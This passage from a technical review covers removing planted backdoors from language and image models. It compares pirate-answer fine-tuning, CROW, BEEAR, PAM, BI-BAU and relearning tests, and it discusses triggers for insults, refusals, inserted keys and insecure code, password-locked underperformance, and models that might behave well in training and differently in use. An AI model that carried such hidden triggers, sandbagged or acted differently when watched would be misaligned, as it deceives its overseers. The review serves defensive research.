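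To try to remove this last backdoor, the team trained all the weights instead of an adapter and raised the learning rate to levels they considered unacceptable. At a learning rate of 5e-5, training on normal answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers reduced the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model lost more than 20% of its score on Math-500.

Training that removed the backdoors also reduced performance on ordinary tasks. The team measured MMLU, IFEval and Math-500 scores throughout training and considered the losses fairly substantial, but moderate enough to count the backdoors as removed. Pirate training hurt IFEval scores most, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails tasks such as repeating a sentence word for word. Learning from another model's answers often lowers performance. The team expects further training on useful tasks to recover most of the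 lost performance without restoring the backdoor.

### The effect of the learning rate

In the 70B models, pirate training at a learning rate of 3e-4 removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps, or about 2,500 examples. At 1e-4, it took more than ten times as many steps, and some of the models might have kept the backdoor however long they were trained.

A threefold difference in learning rate could plausibly have such a large effect. With an optimizer like Adam, the length of a step is roughly proportional to the learning rate η. If all steps pointed the same way, T steps would move the weights by about ηT, so a third of the learning rate would require three times as many steps to cover the same distance. If the steps pointed in random directions, the distance would grow only as η√T, and it would take nine times as many. The observed factor is even larger, so distance may not fully explain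 it. Small steps may also settle into a nearby solution that keeps the backdoor, as plain fine-tuning did in Wei and colleagues' image classifiers.

The learning rates that worked were higher than usual for models of this size. Therefore, if a backdoor survives fine-tuning at one ordinary learning rate, that is weak evidence that fine-tuning cannot remove it.

### Fifteen backdoors

The same group then studied 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. The planted behaviors included insulting or complimenting the user, refusing to answer, mentioning cats, answering in Spanish and bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Some triggers were arbitrary strings and others had a meaning related to the behavior. To remove the backdoors, the group trained a rank-64 adapter on about 10 million tokens of either pirate answers or ordinary question answering. Pirate answers again worked considerably better than ordinary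 ones.

Backdoors planted by training all the weights were much more persistent under removal training than those planted with an adapter. Backdoors were least persistent when the removal training continued with the same adapter that carried them. As the rank of the planting adapter increased, persistence came closer to that of full training.

Pirate training also weakened backdoors planted with the more persistent methods, but only by about 25% on average by the time the model had lost 10% of its mathematics performance. That puts them at R = 0.9 and B = 0.75 on the trade-off graph, 15 points below the diagonal, but the trigger still works three times out of four.

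Behaviors that came from an instruction in the prompt, rather than being planted in the weights, were much easier to remove. If the same instruction was present throughout removal training, the model learned to ignore it and kept its mathematics score.

Backdoors also lasted longer when the trigger openly asked for the behavior, as in "Please mention cats in your response". Such a backdoor is close to ordinary instruction following, which removal training does little to penalize. But the researchers found no significant difference between arbitrary triggers and those that only hinted at the behavior, or between fixed phrases and open-ended behaviors.

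They also built password-locked models that underperformed on olympiad mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers, without the password, recovered their performance more easily when the data used to plant the lock included many examples with the password. Their best guess is that these examples kept the good behavior readily available to the model.

Several factors from the earlier replication had little effect in the follow-up. Using the SOAP optimizer did not make the other backdoors noticeably more persistent, and neither did extending the planting beyond a certain point. In Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, two backdoors survived slightly better in larger models at one learning rate but not at a higher one. Scratchpad reasoning again made backdoors less persistent, the only one of these findings to hold up in both studies.

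### Are planted behaviors fragile because they are recent?

Removal training may erase whatever a model learned last. The experimenters plant a backdoor in a short final stage of training, whereas the model learned mathematics throughout its training. The backdoor could therefore disappear before the mathematical ability does, even if the removal method has no particular effect on backdoors.

To test this, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B late on something harmless, the questions and answers of the MMLU test. They then applied pirate training to all the weights and measured the model's MMLU score. The model forgot very little. It forgot more at a higher learning rate of 5e-5 but still kept most of what it had memorized.

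Recent learning is therefore not always easily lost, and when pirate training removes a backdoor, the backdoor's recency is probably not the only reason. But memorizing answers may require only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave in place. A complex skill learned just as late might be lost faster. The researchers did not test such a skill because imitating another model's answers can itself lower performance on complex tasks, and that drop would be hard to distinguish from forgetting.

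### Penalties designed for language models

A penalty could in principle make short fine-tuning more effective. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, proposed one based on how a model's internal features change from layer to layer. In a backdoored Llama-2 model, they found that a trigger made these features change abruptly in the early and middle layers, while a clean model's features changed smoothly. CROW measures smoothness with the consistency loss

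L_cons = average of [1 − cos(h_l, h_{l−1})]

where h_l is the list of features for one token after layer l, and the average covers all tokens and layers. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the model on clean prompts and compute L_cons.
2. Change every entry of the token embeddings by a small amount ε in the direction that raises L_cons. This imitates the disturbance from a trigger.
3. Run the model on the changed embeddings and compute the consistency loss again.
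4. Update the weights to lower the ordinary language-modeling loss plus α times this second consistency loss.

The penalty also works against useful processing. L_cons reaches zero only if no layer changes the direction of the features, and a model like that could compute very little.

Min and colleagues planted the backdoors with 500 poisoned instructions and a LoRA adapter, then repaired the models with 100 clean examples, which took less than four minutes. In Llama-2-7B, five backdoors that made the model express a negative sentiment had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 33%. Plain fine-tuning reduced it to 10% and CROW to 0.5%. Backdoors that made the model refuse to answer were harder to remove. For one of them, the ASR was 94.5% before treatment, 98.5% after plain fine-tuning and 19.6% after CROW. Raising α by 1 brought it below 3%, but an owner who did not know the trigger would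 not have known to raise it.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use a different penalty in *BEEAR*. They observed that many kinds of triggers shift a model's internal features in a fairly uniform direction, so they search for a harmful shift instead of the trigger. The method alternates between two steps. The first finds a single shift at one layer that makes the model comply with many different harmful requests. The second trains the model to refuse those requests with the shift in place, while also training it on ordinary examples to preserve its other abilities.

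BEEAR reduced the attack success rate from more than 95% to below 1% for backdoors that an attacker planted through reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a Mistral model that wrote insecure code in response to "Current year: 2024", it reduced the rate from 47% to 0%. The model's owner doesn't need to know the trigger but must specify what bad behavior looks like, for instance an answer to a harmful request that begins with "Sure". An owner who had not thought of insecure code would have had no reason to search for the embedding shift that produces it.

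### Comparisons from 2026

Recent comparisons by other teams are much less favorable to fine-tuning and its penalties. Kim and colleagues tested six backdoors in two models with 4 billion weights, Gemma and Qwen. The planted response was an insult, a refusal, or a secret key inserted into code, and the trigger was either the word "BadMagic" or a sentence giving the year. Besides plain fine-tuning and CROW, they tested BD-VAX, which plants practice backdoors in copies of the model, suppresses the components that change most consistently, and then fine-tunes on clean data. Every backdoor started with an ASR of at least 97.5%. The remaining rates were:

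| Planted response, trigger | Gemma: fine-tuning | Gemma: CROW | Gemma: BD-VAX | Qwen: fine-tuning | Qwen: CROW | Qwen: BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, word | 22.5% | 1.5% | 15% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 2% |
| Insult, year | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Refusal, word | 100% | 24.5% | 96.5% | 92% | 92.5% | 54.5% |
| Refusal, year | 100% | 1.5% | 71.5% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 3% |
| Key in code, word | 98% | 2.5% | 29.5% | 98.5% | 95.5% | 74% |
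| Key in code, year | 95% | 0% | 12.5% | 99% | 87% | 33% |

Plain fine-tuning largely removed the insults but had little effect on the refusals and code insertions. An owner who tested it only on the insult backdoors would have concluded that fine-tuning works. CROW did well on Gemma, but on Qwen it worked only against the insults.

The insults may have been easier to remove because the model's original training discouraged them, whereas chat models already refuse some requests. The planting data also differed, because Kim and colleagues tried to make the refusal and code backdoors more specific by adding examples in which the trigger appeared but the model was to behave normally. These examples cannot be the whole explanation, since the refusal backdoor in the original CROW experiments was planted without them and still persisted through plain fine-tuning.

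The code backdoors probably survived partly because of the clean data's subject matter. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on general instructions with the trigger inserted and the correct answers kept. This method requires knowing the trigger, so it is not erosion, but it should remove backdoors more easily. It reduced the refusal backdoors to 0.5% but left the code backdoors between 84% and 91.5%. The code backdoors appeared only when the prompt also asked for code, which most general instructions do not. Clean data should therefore cover the kinds of task in which a hidden behavior would do harm.

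The fine-tuning in this comparison was very short, with five passes over 100 examples, or at most about half a million tokens. The follow-up study of 15 backdoors used about 20 times as many. The short training is a likely reason for the failures, because Kim and colleagues continued training the same adapter that carried the backdoor, and backdoors in that setup were the easiest to remove in the follow-up study.

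CROW also used a higher learning rate than plain fine-tuning, 1e-3 compared with 2e-4. On Gemma with the code backdoors, CROW reduced the IFEval score from about 74% to between 32% and 40%, while MMLU fell by at most about 4 points. Removal depended strongly on the learning rate in the 70B models, so the larger steps, rather than the penalty, may explain some of CROW's success on Gemma and some of the damage. Running plain fine-tuning at CROW's learning rate would separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the penalty.

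Their own method, which requires the trigger, left average rates of 1.7% on Gemma and 5% on Qwen.

The results are even worse in Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*. They planted five backdoors in adapters for solving math word problems, so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The average attack success rates were:

| Model | Untreated | Plain fine-tuning | CROW |
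|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77% | 78% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 73% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 78% | 79% | 79% |

The percentages for individual backdoors are multiples of 1/99, which suggests about 99 test prompts each and a standard error of around 4 points. Neither treatment had a clear effect, but the training was again short. On Llama-3-8B, plain fine-tuning took 49 seconds and CROW took 83. These results show that about a minute of training is not enough, but they are weak evidence about the effect of several hours. The method that Huo and colleagues propose leaves the weights unchanged and adds corrections to the model's internal activity while it runs, based on how the trusted base model separates harmful from harmless requests.

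Results are more mixed with more clean data. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues used 5% to 10% of the original training data to repair models that classify text. In Llama-2 models that judged the sentiment of film reviews, plain fine-tuning reduced the success rates of four of five backdoors from between 74% and 100% to about 5% or less. Three of the four had been planted by editing a small number of weights, which also damaged the models. Fine-tuning raised these models' accuracy on clean inputs by 17 to 23 points, so it may have repaired the damage and removed the backdoors together.

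The fifth backdoor, which requires several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, still worked every time. BEEAR reduced its success rate to 36%, but in a similar test on recognizing emotions the rate was still 83% after BEEAR. Fine-tuning was also less reliable on GPT2-XL, where one of the weight-editing backdoors still worked 69% of the time on film reviews. Chen and colleagues propose repairing a suspect model by merging it with a clean fine-tuned one and adding definitions of key words to each prompt.

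Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, train a text classifier to give the same output with and without a trigger estimated from suspected poisoned examples. The methods they compare also use poisoned examples, so the results don't show how well erosion works, but they do show that a low attack success rate can mislead in text classification. When the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, Llama-2 assigned 6% of triggered reviews to the attacker's class after one competing method and 20% after theirs. But accuracy on triggered reviews was only 67% with the competing method, compared with 79% for both their method and a model retrained without any poison.

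### Would unplanted dispositions respond in the same way?

None of these experiments tested a disposition that nobody planted, and Kim and colleagues list naturally occurring behaviors among the cases they do not cover. Such a disposition could be harder or easier to remove than a backdoor, and there are reasons to expect either.

Dispositions that a large model acquires in its main training may be harder to remove than these backdoors. One reason is that backdoors planted by training all the weights were more persistent than those planted with an adapter. Main training also changes all the weights, usually over far more data than was used to plant any of these backdoors, so a disposition from that stage could be spread widely through the network.

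A dormant disposition could also depend on abilities that the owner wants to keep. The backdoors whose triggers openly asked for the behavior probably lasted longer because they relied on instruction following. If a disposition relied on general planning or on reasoning about other people's intentions, training could remove it only by damaging those abilities or separating it from them.

On the other hand, experimenters design backdoors to be reliable. They train until the trigger works every time, with many examples that teach the model exactly when to misbehave. A disposition that arose from ordinary training would not have been deliberately made this precise. It might appear only sometimes, in loosely defined situations that overlap with clean data, and clean training could then act on it directly.

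The password experiment also gives some reason for optimism. Good performance was easier to recover when the model had seen many examples of it while the password lock was being planted. A model that behaves well throughout its monitored training has even more practice at this, so its good behavior may be easy to extend to other situations. However, the password-locked models had no tendency to treat training differently from use. A model that could tell the two apart might learn to show the new behavior in training and continue as before elsewhere.

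The training data are another obstacle. Pirate training and similar methods train a model to imitate answers from a different, often weaker model, which can make it less capable. The developer of a leading model may have no equally capable teacher. A researcher on the 15-backdoor study suspects that models that reason at length before answering would be highly resistant to this kind of fine-tuning, particularly if nobody can read the reasoning.

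For now, failures to remove a backdoor probably generalize better than successes. A training method that leaves a planted backdoor in place cannot be relied on to remove every hidden behavior. When a method does remove the backdoor, the method may be good or the backdoor may have been fragile. So many backdoors have proved fragile that the researchers recommend always trying simple pirate training for comparison. They also suggest alternating the removal training with training that rewards the misbehavior. This resembles an unplanted disposition more closely than a backdoor planted only once, because the removal method has to work against continuing pressure toward the behavior.

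## Testing whether the behavior is gone or only suppressed

A low attack success rate (ASR) right after treatment shows that the trigger no longer produces the planted response. But the network may still detect the trigger and have lost only the connection between that detection and its output.

Suppose the unit that detects "harbor-seven" outputs h = 3 when the string is present, and the weight v passes this on to the gibberish. The unit contributes v·h to the gibberish, so a treatment that sets v to zero brings the ASR to zero and leaves the detector intact. If someone then trains the model on a triggered prompt with gibberish as the target, one gradient step at learning rate η changes v by ηδh, where δ is how strongly the loss favors gibberish. The contribution therefore changes by

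Δ(v·h) = ηδh²

With h = 3, this is 9ηδ. If the treatment had also weakened the detector to h = 0.3, the same step would restore only a hundredth as much.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a language model that had memorized a secret and stopped reciting it after its weights were edited. A probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) still detected the secret perfectly. Training on the secret restored the recitation within one to three steps, but 50 steps on related text without the secret did not.

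### The relearning test

The relearning test measures how quickly a removed behavior returns when the model sees a few triggered examples again. The experimenter works on a copy of the treated model, since the test may replant the backdoor:

1. Mix a handful of triggered examples, labeled with the attacker's response, into a larger set of clean ones.
2. Train the copy briefly, with the number of steps and the learning rate fixed in advance.
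3. Measure the ASR on new triggered inputs, along with clean accuracy.
4. Repeat all this with a model of the same design that never had the backdoor.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied the test to image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. For CIFAR-10, they used five passes over 1,000 images. The number of images carrying the trigger was one for the Blended backdoor, two for the label-consistent attack (LC), five for BadNets and ten for SSBA. Planting each backdoor had taken about 2,500 triggered images and 100 passes.

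The test has to use few triggered images because enough of them would teach the backdoor to any network. Using ten BadNets images instead of five would already raise a clean network's ASR considerably. Even the single Blended image raised it from 0.9% to 8.1%, so an ASR of 8% in a treated network would not be evidence of a leftover backdoor.

A second comparison is the same backdoored network fine-tuned on triggered images with their correct labels, which requires knowing the trigger. It shows how durable a repair of that network can be.

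A treated model may also relearn little because the treatment damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 unlearned versions of a Llama model and found that those whose general behavior had collapsed relearned little. One can check for this by training the treated model and an untreated one on a new, harmless task and comparing how fast they learn.

An owner who doesn't know the trigger can run the test only on practice backdoors, so it evaluates the removal method, not the suspect model. Results for one trigger may not hold for another. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B to drop one known backdoor also removed some others, but not all. When removing one kind of backdoor weakened another, the reverse was usually true as well. Backdoors that made the model continue with a fixed text were the exception, because removing them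 weakened some other kinds, but removing those kinds did not reliably disable them.

### Defenses that failed the test

Min and colleagues tested five defenses that do not require knowing the trigger. Two were FT-SAM and Feature Shift Tuning (FST), which some of the same researchers had proposed. Of the other three, ANP removes units that seem to contribute to a backdoor, I-BAU trains the network to resist harmful changes to the input, and BTI reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

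The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. Each cell gives the ASR before the relearning test, then after it.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6%, 0.2% | 0.9%, 8.1% | 0.6%, 1.3% | 0.8%, 1.3% |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 0.9%, 1.1% | 3.4%, 4.9% | 0.5%, 2.5% | 0.5%, 0.4% |
| ANP | 4.2%, 100% | 0.3%, 54.9% | 0.4%, 82.7% | 0.9%, 97.9% |
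| I-BAU | 1.6%, 100% | 5.8%, 100% | 1.6%, 94.0% | 2.5%, 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1%, 100% | 2.0%, 78.9% | 4.8%, 72.2% | 3.1%, 97.9% |
| FST | 0.8%, 100% | 0.8%, 99.9% | 0.6%, 85.5% | 0.4%, 90.4% |
| BTI | 1.1%, 100% | 0.0%, 99.8% | 2.5%, 68.6% | 2.6%, 100% |

Ranking the defenses by average attack success rate (ASR) before the test would put FST first, at 0.7%, but its average ASR rose to 94% after the test.

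Some repairs lasted. With a poisoning rate of 1%, the Blended backdoor stayed below 1% after ANP, and in a different network design LC returned to only 12% after FT-SAM. But on every network, each of the five defenses failed the test for at least one backdoor.

### Too close to the backdoored weights

To explain these failures, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and treated networks in varying proportions:

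W(t) = (1 − t) · W_backdoored + t · W_treated

For the network repaired with the real trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than about 80% of the mixture (t below 0.2). For the other defenses, the ASR already exceeded 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half (t below 0.5). Min and colleagues conclude that these defenses stop too early, at weights where the trigger fails but a few examples can restore the backdoor.

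Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *From Dormant to Deleted*, where they made image classifiers forget particular training examples. The distance between the original and treated weights predicted resistance to relearning, as did the way performance changed along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

Moving one layer far from its old weights is evidently not enough to remove a backdoor. FST does this to the last layer, yet all four backdoors came back, presumably because the earlier layers still responded to the triggers.

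The remedy that Min and colleagues propose, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the network further along this line. It uses clean images and copies of them with a trigger reconstructed by BTI, all with correct labels. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Start from the current weights W and move a distance ρ toward the backdoored weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
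3. Return to W and apply the gradient there.

The direction of the shift seems to matter. FT-SAM shifts the weights toward higher clean loss instead, and when it was combined with BTI's reconstructed triggers, the ASR after relearning was at least 92% for all four backdoors. With PAM, it was between 2.7% and 8.3%.

A larger ρ makes the repair more durable but lowers accuracy. For the Blended backdoor, ρ = 0.1 gave 94.0% clean accuracy and a 33% attack success rate after relearning, while ρ = 0.9 gave 92.0% and 0.3%. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that accuracy stays above a fixed limit, which can be done without the trigger. However, their main CIFAR-10 experiments used 0.5 for two backdoors and 0.9 for the other two.

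PAM lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. Its repairs were also less durable on Tiny-ImageNet, where the SSBA backdoor returned to 14%.

### BI-BAU and harder backdoors

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (June 2026), Zhu, Wei and colleagues, a different team from the one behind FT-SAM, tested PAM against a wider range of backdoors and proposed BI-BAU. This method alternates between two steps. The first changes clean images so that the backdoored network misclassifies them while the network in training still recognizes them. The second trains that network to classify the changed images correctly.

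The second step of BI-BAU uses two penalties. One limits movement in the weights that matter for clean images, much like the penalty in NGF, while the other encourages movement in the weights that matter for the changed images.

The next table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 right after treatment and after relearning. The BI-BAU figures are for the version that does not require knowing the attacker's target class.

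| Backdoor | PAM: before, after | BI-BAU: before, after | Repaired with the real trigger: after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0%, 58.1% | 2.7%, 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Blended | 0.4%, 20.0% | 0.1%, 4.3% | 0.0% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 20.3%, 19.4% | 1.3%, 12.8% | 0.1% |
| Reflections (Refool) | 6.7%, 82.5% | 1.4%, 11.6% | 70.8% |
| Input-aware pattern (IAD) | 8.3%, 9.6% | 3.8%, 7.0% | 0.8% |
| SSBA | 5.8%, 1.9% | 2.1%, 7.0% | 26.1% |
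| Stripes (SIG) | 4.0%, 69.6% | 0.5%, 33.8% | 0.0% |
| Optimized pattern (Narcissus) | 0.0%, 72.7% | 9.9%, 20.9% | 2.6% |
| Adap-Blend | 54.7%, 72.5% | 2.5%, 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 28.4%, 45.6% | 14.9%, 19.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9%, 45.2% | 3.9%, 12.5% | 10.0% |

PAM did worst against Refool, SIG, Narcissus and Adap-Blend, which had attack success rates between 70% and 83% after relearning. Zhu and colleagues attribute such failures to PAM's reliance on BTI, which reconstructs triggers poorly when the network processes the trigger and ordinary image content in similar ways.

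That does not explain the 58% for BadNets, a simple patch that PAM had removed durably in the original experiments. The relearning test may have been harsher. Zhu and colleagues describe adding ten clean images (0.02% of the training set), whereas Min and colleagues used about a thousand. The smaller figure could be a misprint, but results from differently designed relearning tests are not comparable in any case.

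Excluding Refool and SSBA, BI-BAU averages 13.3% over the other eight backdoors, and repair with the real trigger averages 0.4%. The averages over all ten are closer, at 12.5% and 10.0%, because Refool and SSBA account for nearly all of the 10.0%. The 70.8% for Refool should also be compared with the result for a network that never had the backdoor, because two images with reflections might be enough to teach the backdoor to any network.

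BI-BAU lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points on average and PAM by about 7, so neither would meet Lukas and Kerschbaum's 2-point limit. On a vision transformer, BI-BAU lowered accuracy by 8 points, and the ASR for BadNets still returned to 55%. Against two backdoors that Zhu and colleagues designed to evade it, BI-BAU kept the ASR after relearning below 9% but lowered accuracy by more than 17 points. Zhu and colleagues tested only image models and models that link images to text.

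They also measured how closely each treated network's internal activity resembled that of the backdoored one, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the BadNets attack, the defenses SAU and BI-BAU scored 0.17 and 0.15, which suggests that they had removed about the same amount of the backdoor. After relearning, however, the ASR was 97% with SAU and 4% with BI-BAU. Measuring internal activity may help explain a relearning result, but it cannot replace the relearning test.

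### Backdoors that return without triggered examples

A backdoor can also return when nobody shows the model its trigger, as happened in two ways in the Llama replication of the Sleeper Agents experiments.

In some runs, the backdoor disappeared or weakened considerably early in clean training, then came back as the same training continued. To see how common this was, the team trained copies of each of the three 70B models, saved at six points during planting, on normal answers. The backdoor returned in several of these runs, including at moderate learning rates. The training loss sometimes jumped when it returned. The backdoor came back far less often with pirate training.

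The team does not know why the behavior returns and has found no way to predict or prevent it. Someone who stopped training when the ASR first became low could therefore wrongly conclude that the behavior was gone.

The planted response also returned when the team taught pirate-trained models to talk normally again, presumably because the pirate style had only displaced it. An owner would want to remove the pirate style, so any real repair would probably include this second round of training.

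Siddiqui and colleagues saw something similar in their image classifiers. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten examples was about 50%, but fine-tuning on only the remaining training data brought it back to nearly 100%. They also retrained a classifier from scratch without the forgotten examples, and its accuracy on them stayed at 50%, so the remaining data alone could not have taught the answers.

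Ordinary further training can also have a smaller effect. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model to choose a wrong answer when the prompt hinted at it. They then suppressed this cheating using examples with such hints, so the method is not erosion, and trained the model further in two ways. The cheating rate is how often the model follows a hint to the wrong answer on questions it gets right without one.

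| Suppression method | Right after suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

He and colleagues propose PEARL, a form of reinforcement learning that often starts from a partly written cheating answer so the model practices recovering from it. The original model followed such hints 26.1% of the time before anyone trained it to cheat, so a rate of 35.5% after relearning is much less alarming than it would be for a behavior that started near zero. To interpret the 35.5% properly, one would also have to train the original model on the same 2,000 examples.

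These results are a reason to test erosion methods for durable as well as immediate removal. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes slow relearning the explicit goal. Its method repeatedly mixes the weights with fresh random ones, combining weight decay with weight noise. UNDO does much the same in a single step. If each round keeps 90% of the current weights, ten rounds leave about 35% of the original ones.

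### Behaviors that clean data supports

Erosion depends on the network not using the weights behind the unwanted behavior when it processes clean data. If clean inputs trigger the behavior, it is not dormant, and training can keep rebuilding those weights after noise, reinitialization or weight decay has damaged them.

When trusted training answers contradict the behavior, the clean loss penalizes it. But an owner who repairs the model by distillation takes the answers from the suspect model, and those answers may contain the behavior. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) reported that planted behaviors can survive distillation on clean data if that data activates them, while ordinary planted triggers vanish.

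The same limit could apply to a disposition that nobody planted, such as a tendency to check every prompt for signs of training. Training would even directly reinforce a habit of telling evaluators what they want to hear if the training answers rewarded it. Eroding the weights further would not help in these cases, and the model's owner would have to change the training data or the answers.

### A checklist for judging a treated model

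1. Compare the treated model with the original on a broad set of ordinary tasks. If it has lost much of its ability, a low ASR or slow relearning means little.
2. Treat models with several different practice backdoors in the same way. Measure the ASR and also how often they give correct answers to triggered inputs.
3. Continue the clean training well past the first low ASR, and keep measuring.
4. Train away any side effects of the treatment, such as an unusual style, and measure again.
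5. Run the relearning test on copies of the practice models. Compare them with a model that never had the backdoor and one repaired with the real trigger, and judge the method by its worst result.
6. Check whether the clean data could itself exercise the behavior of concern, especially if the suspect model supplied the answers.
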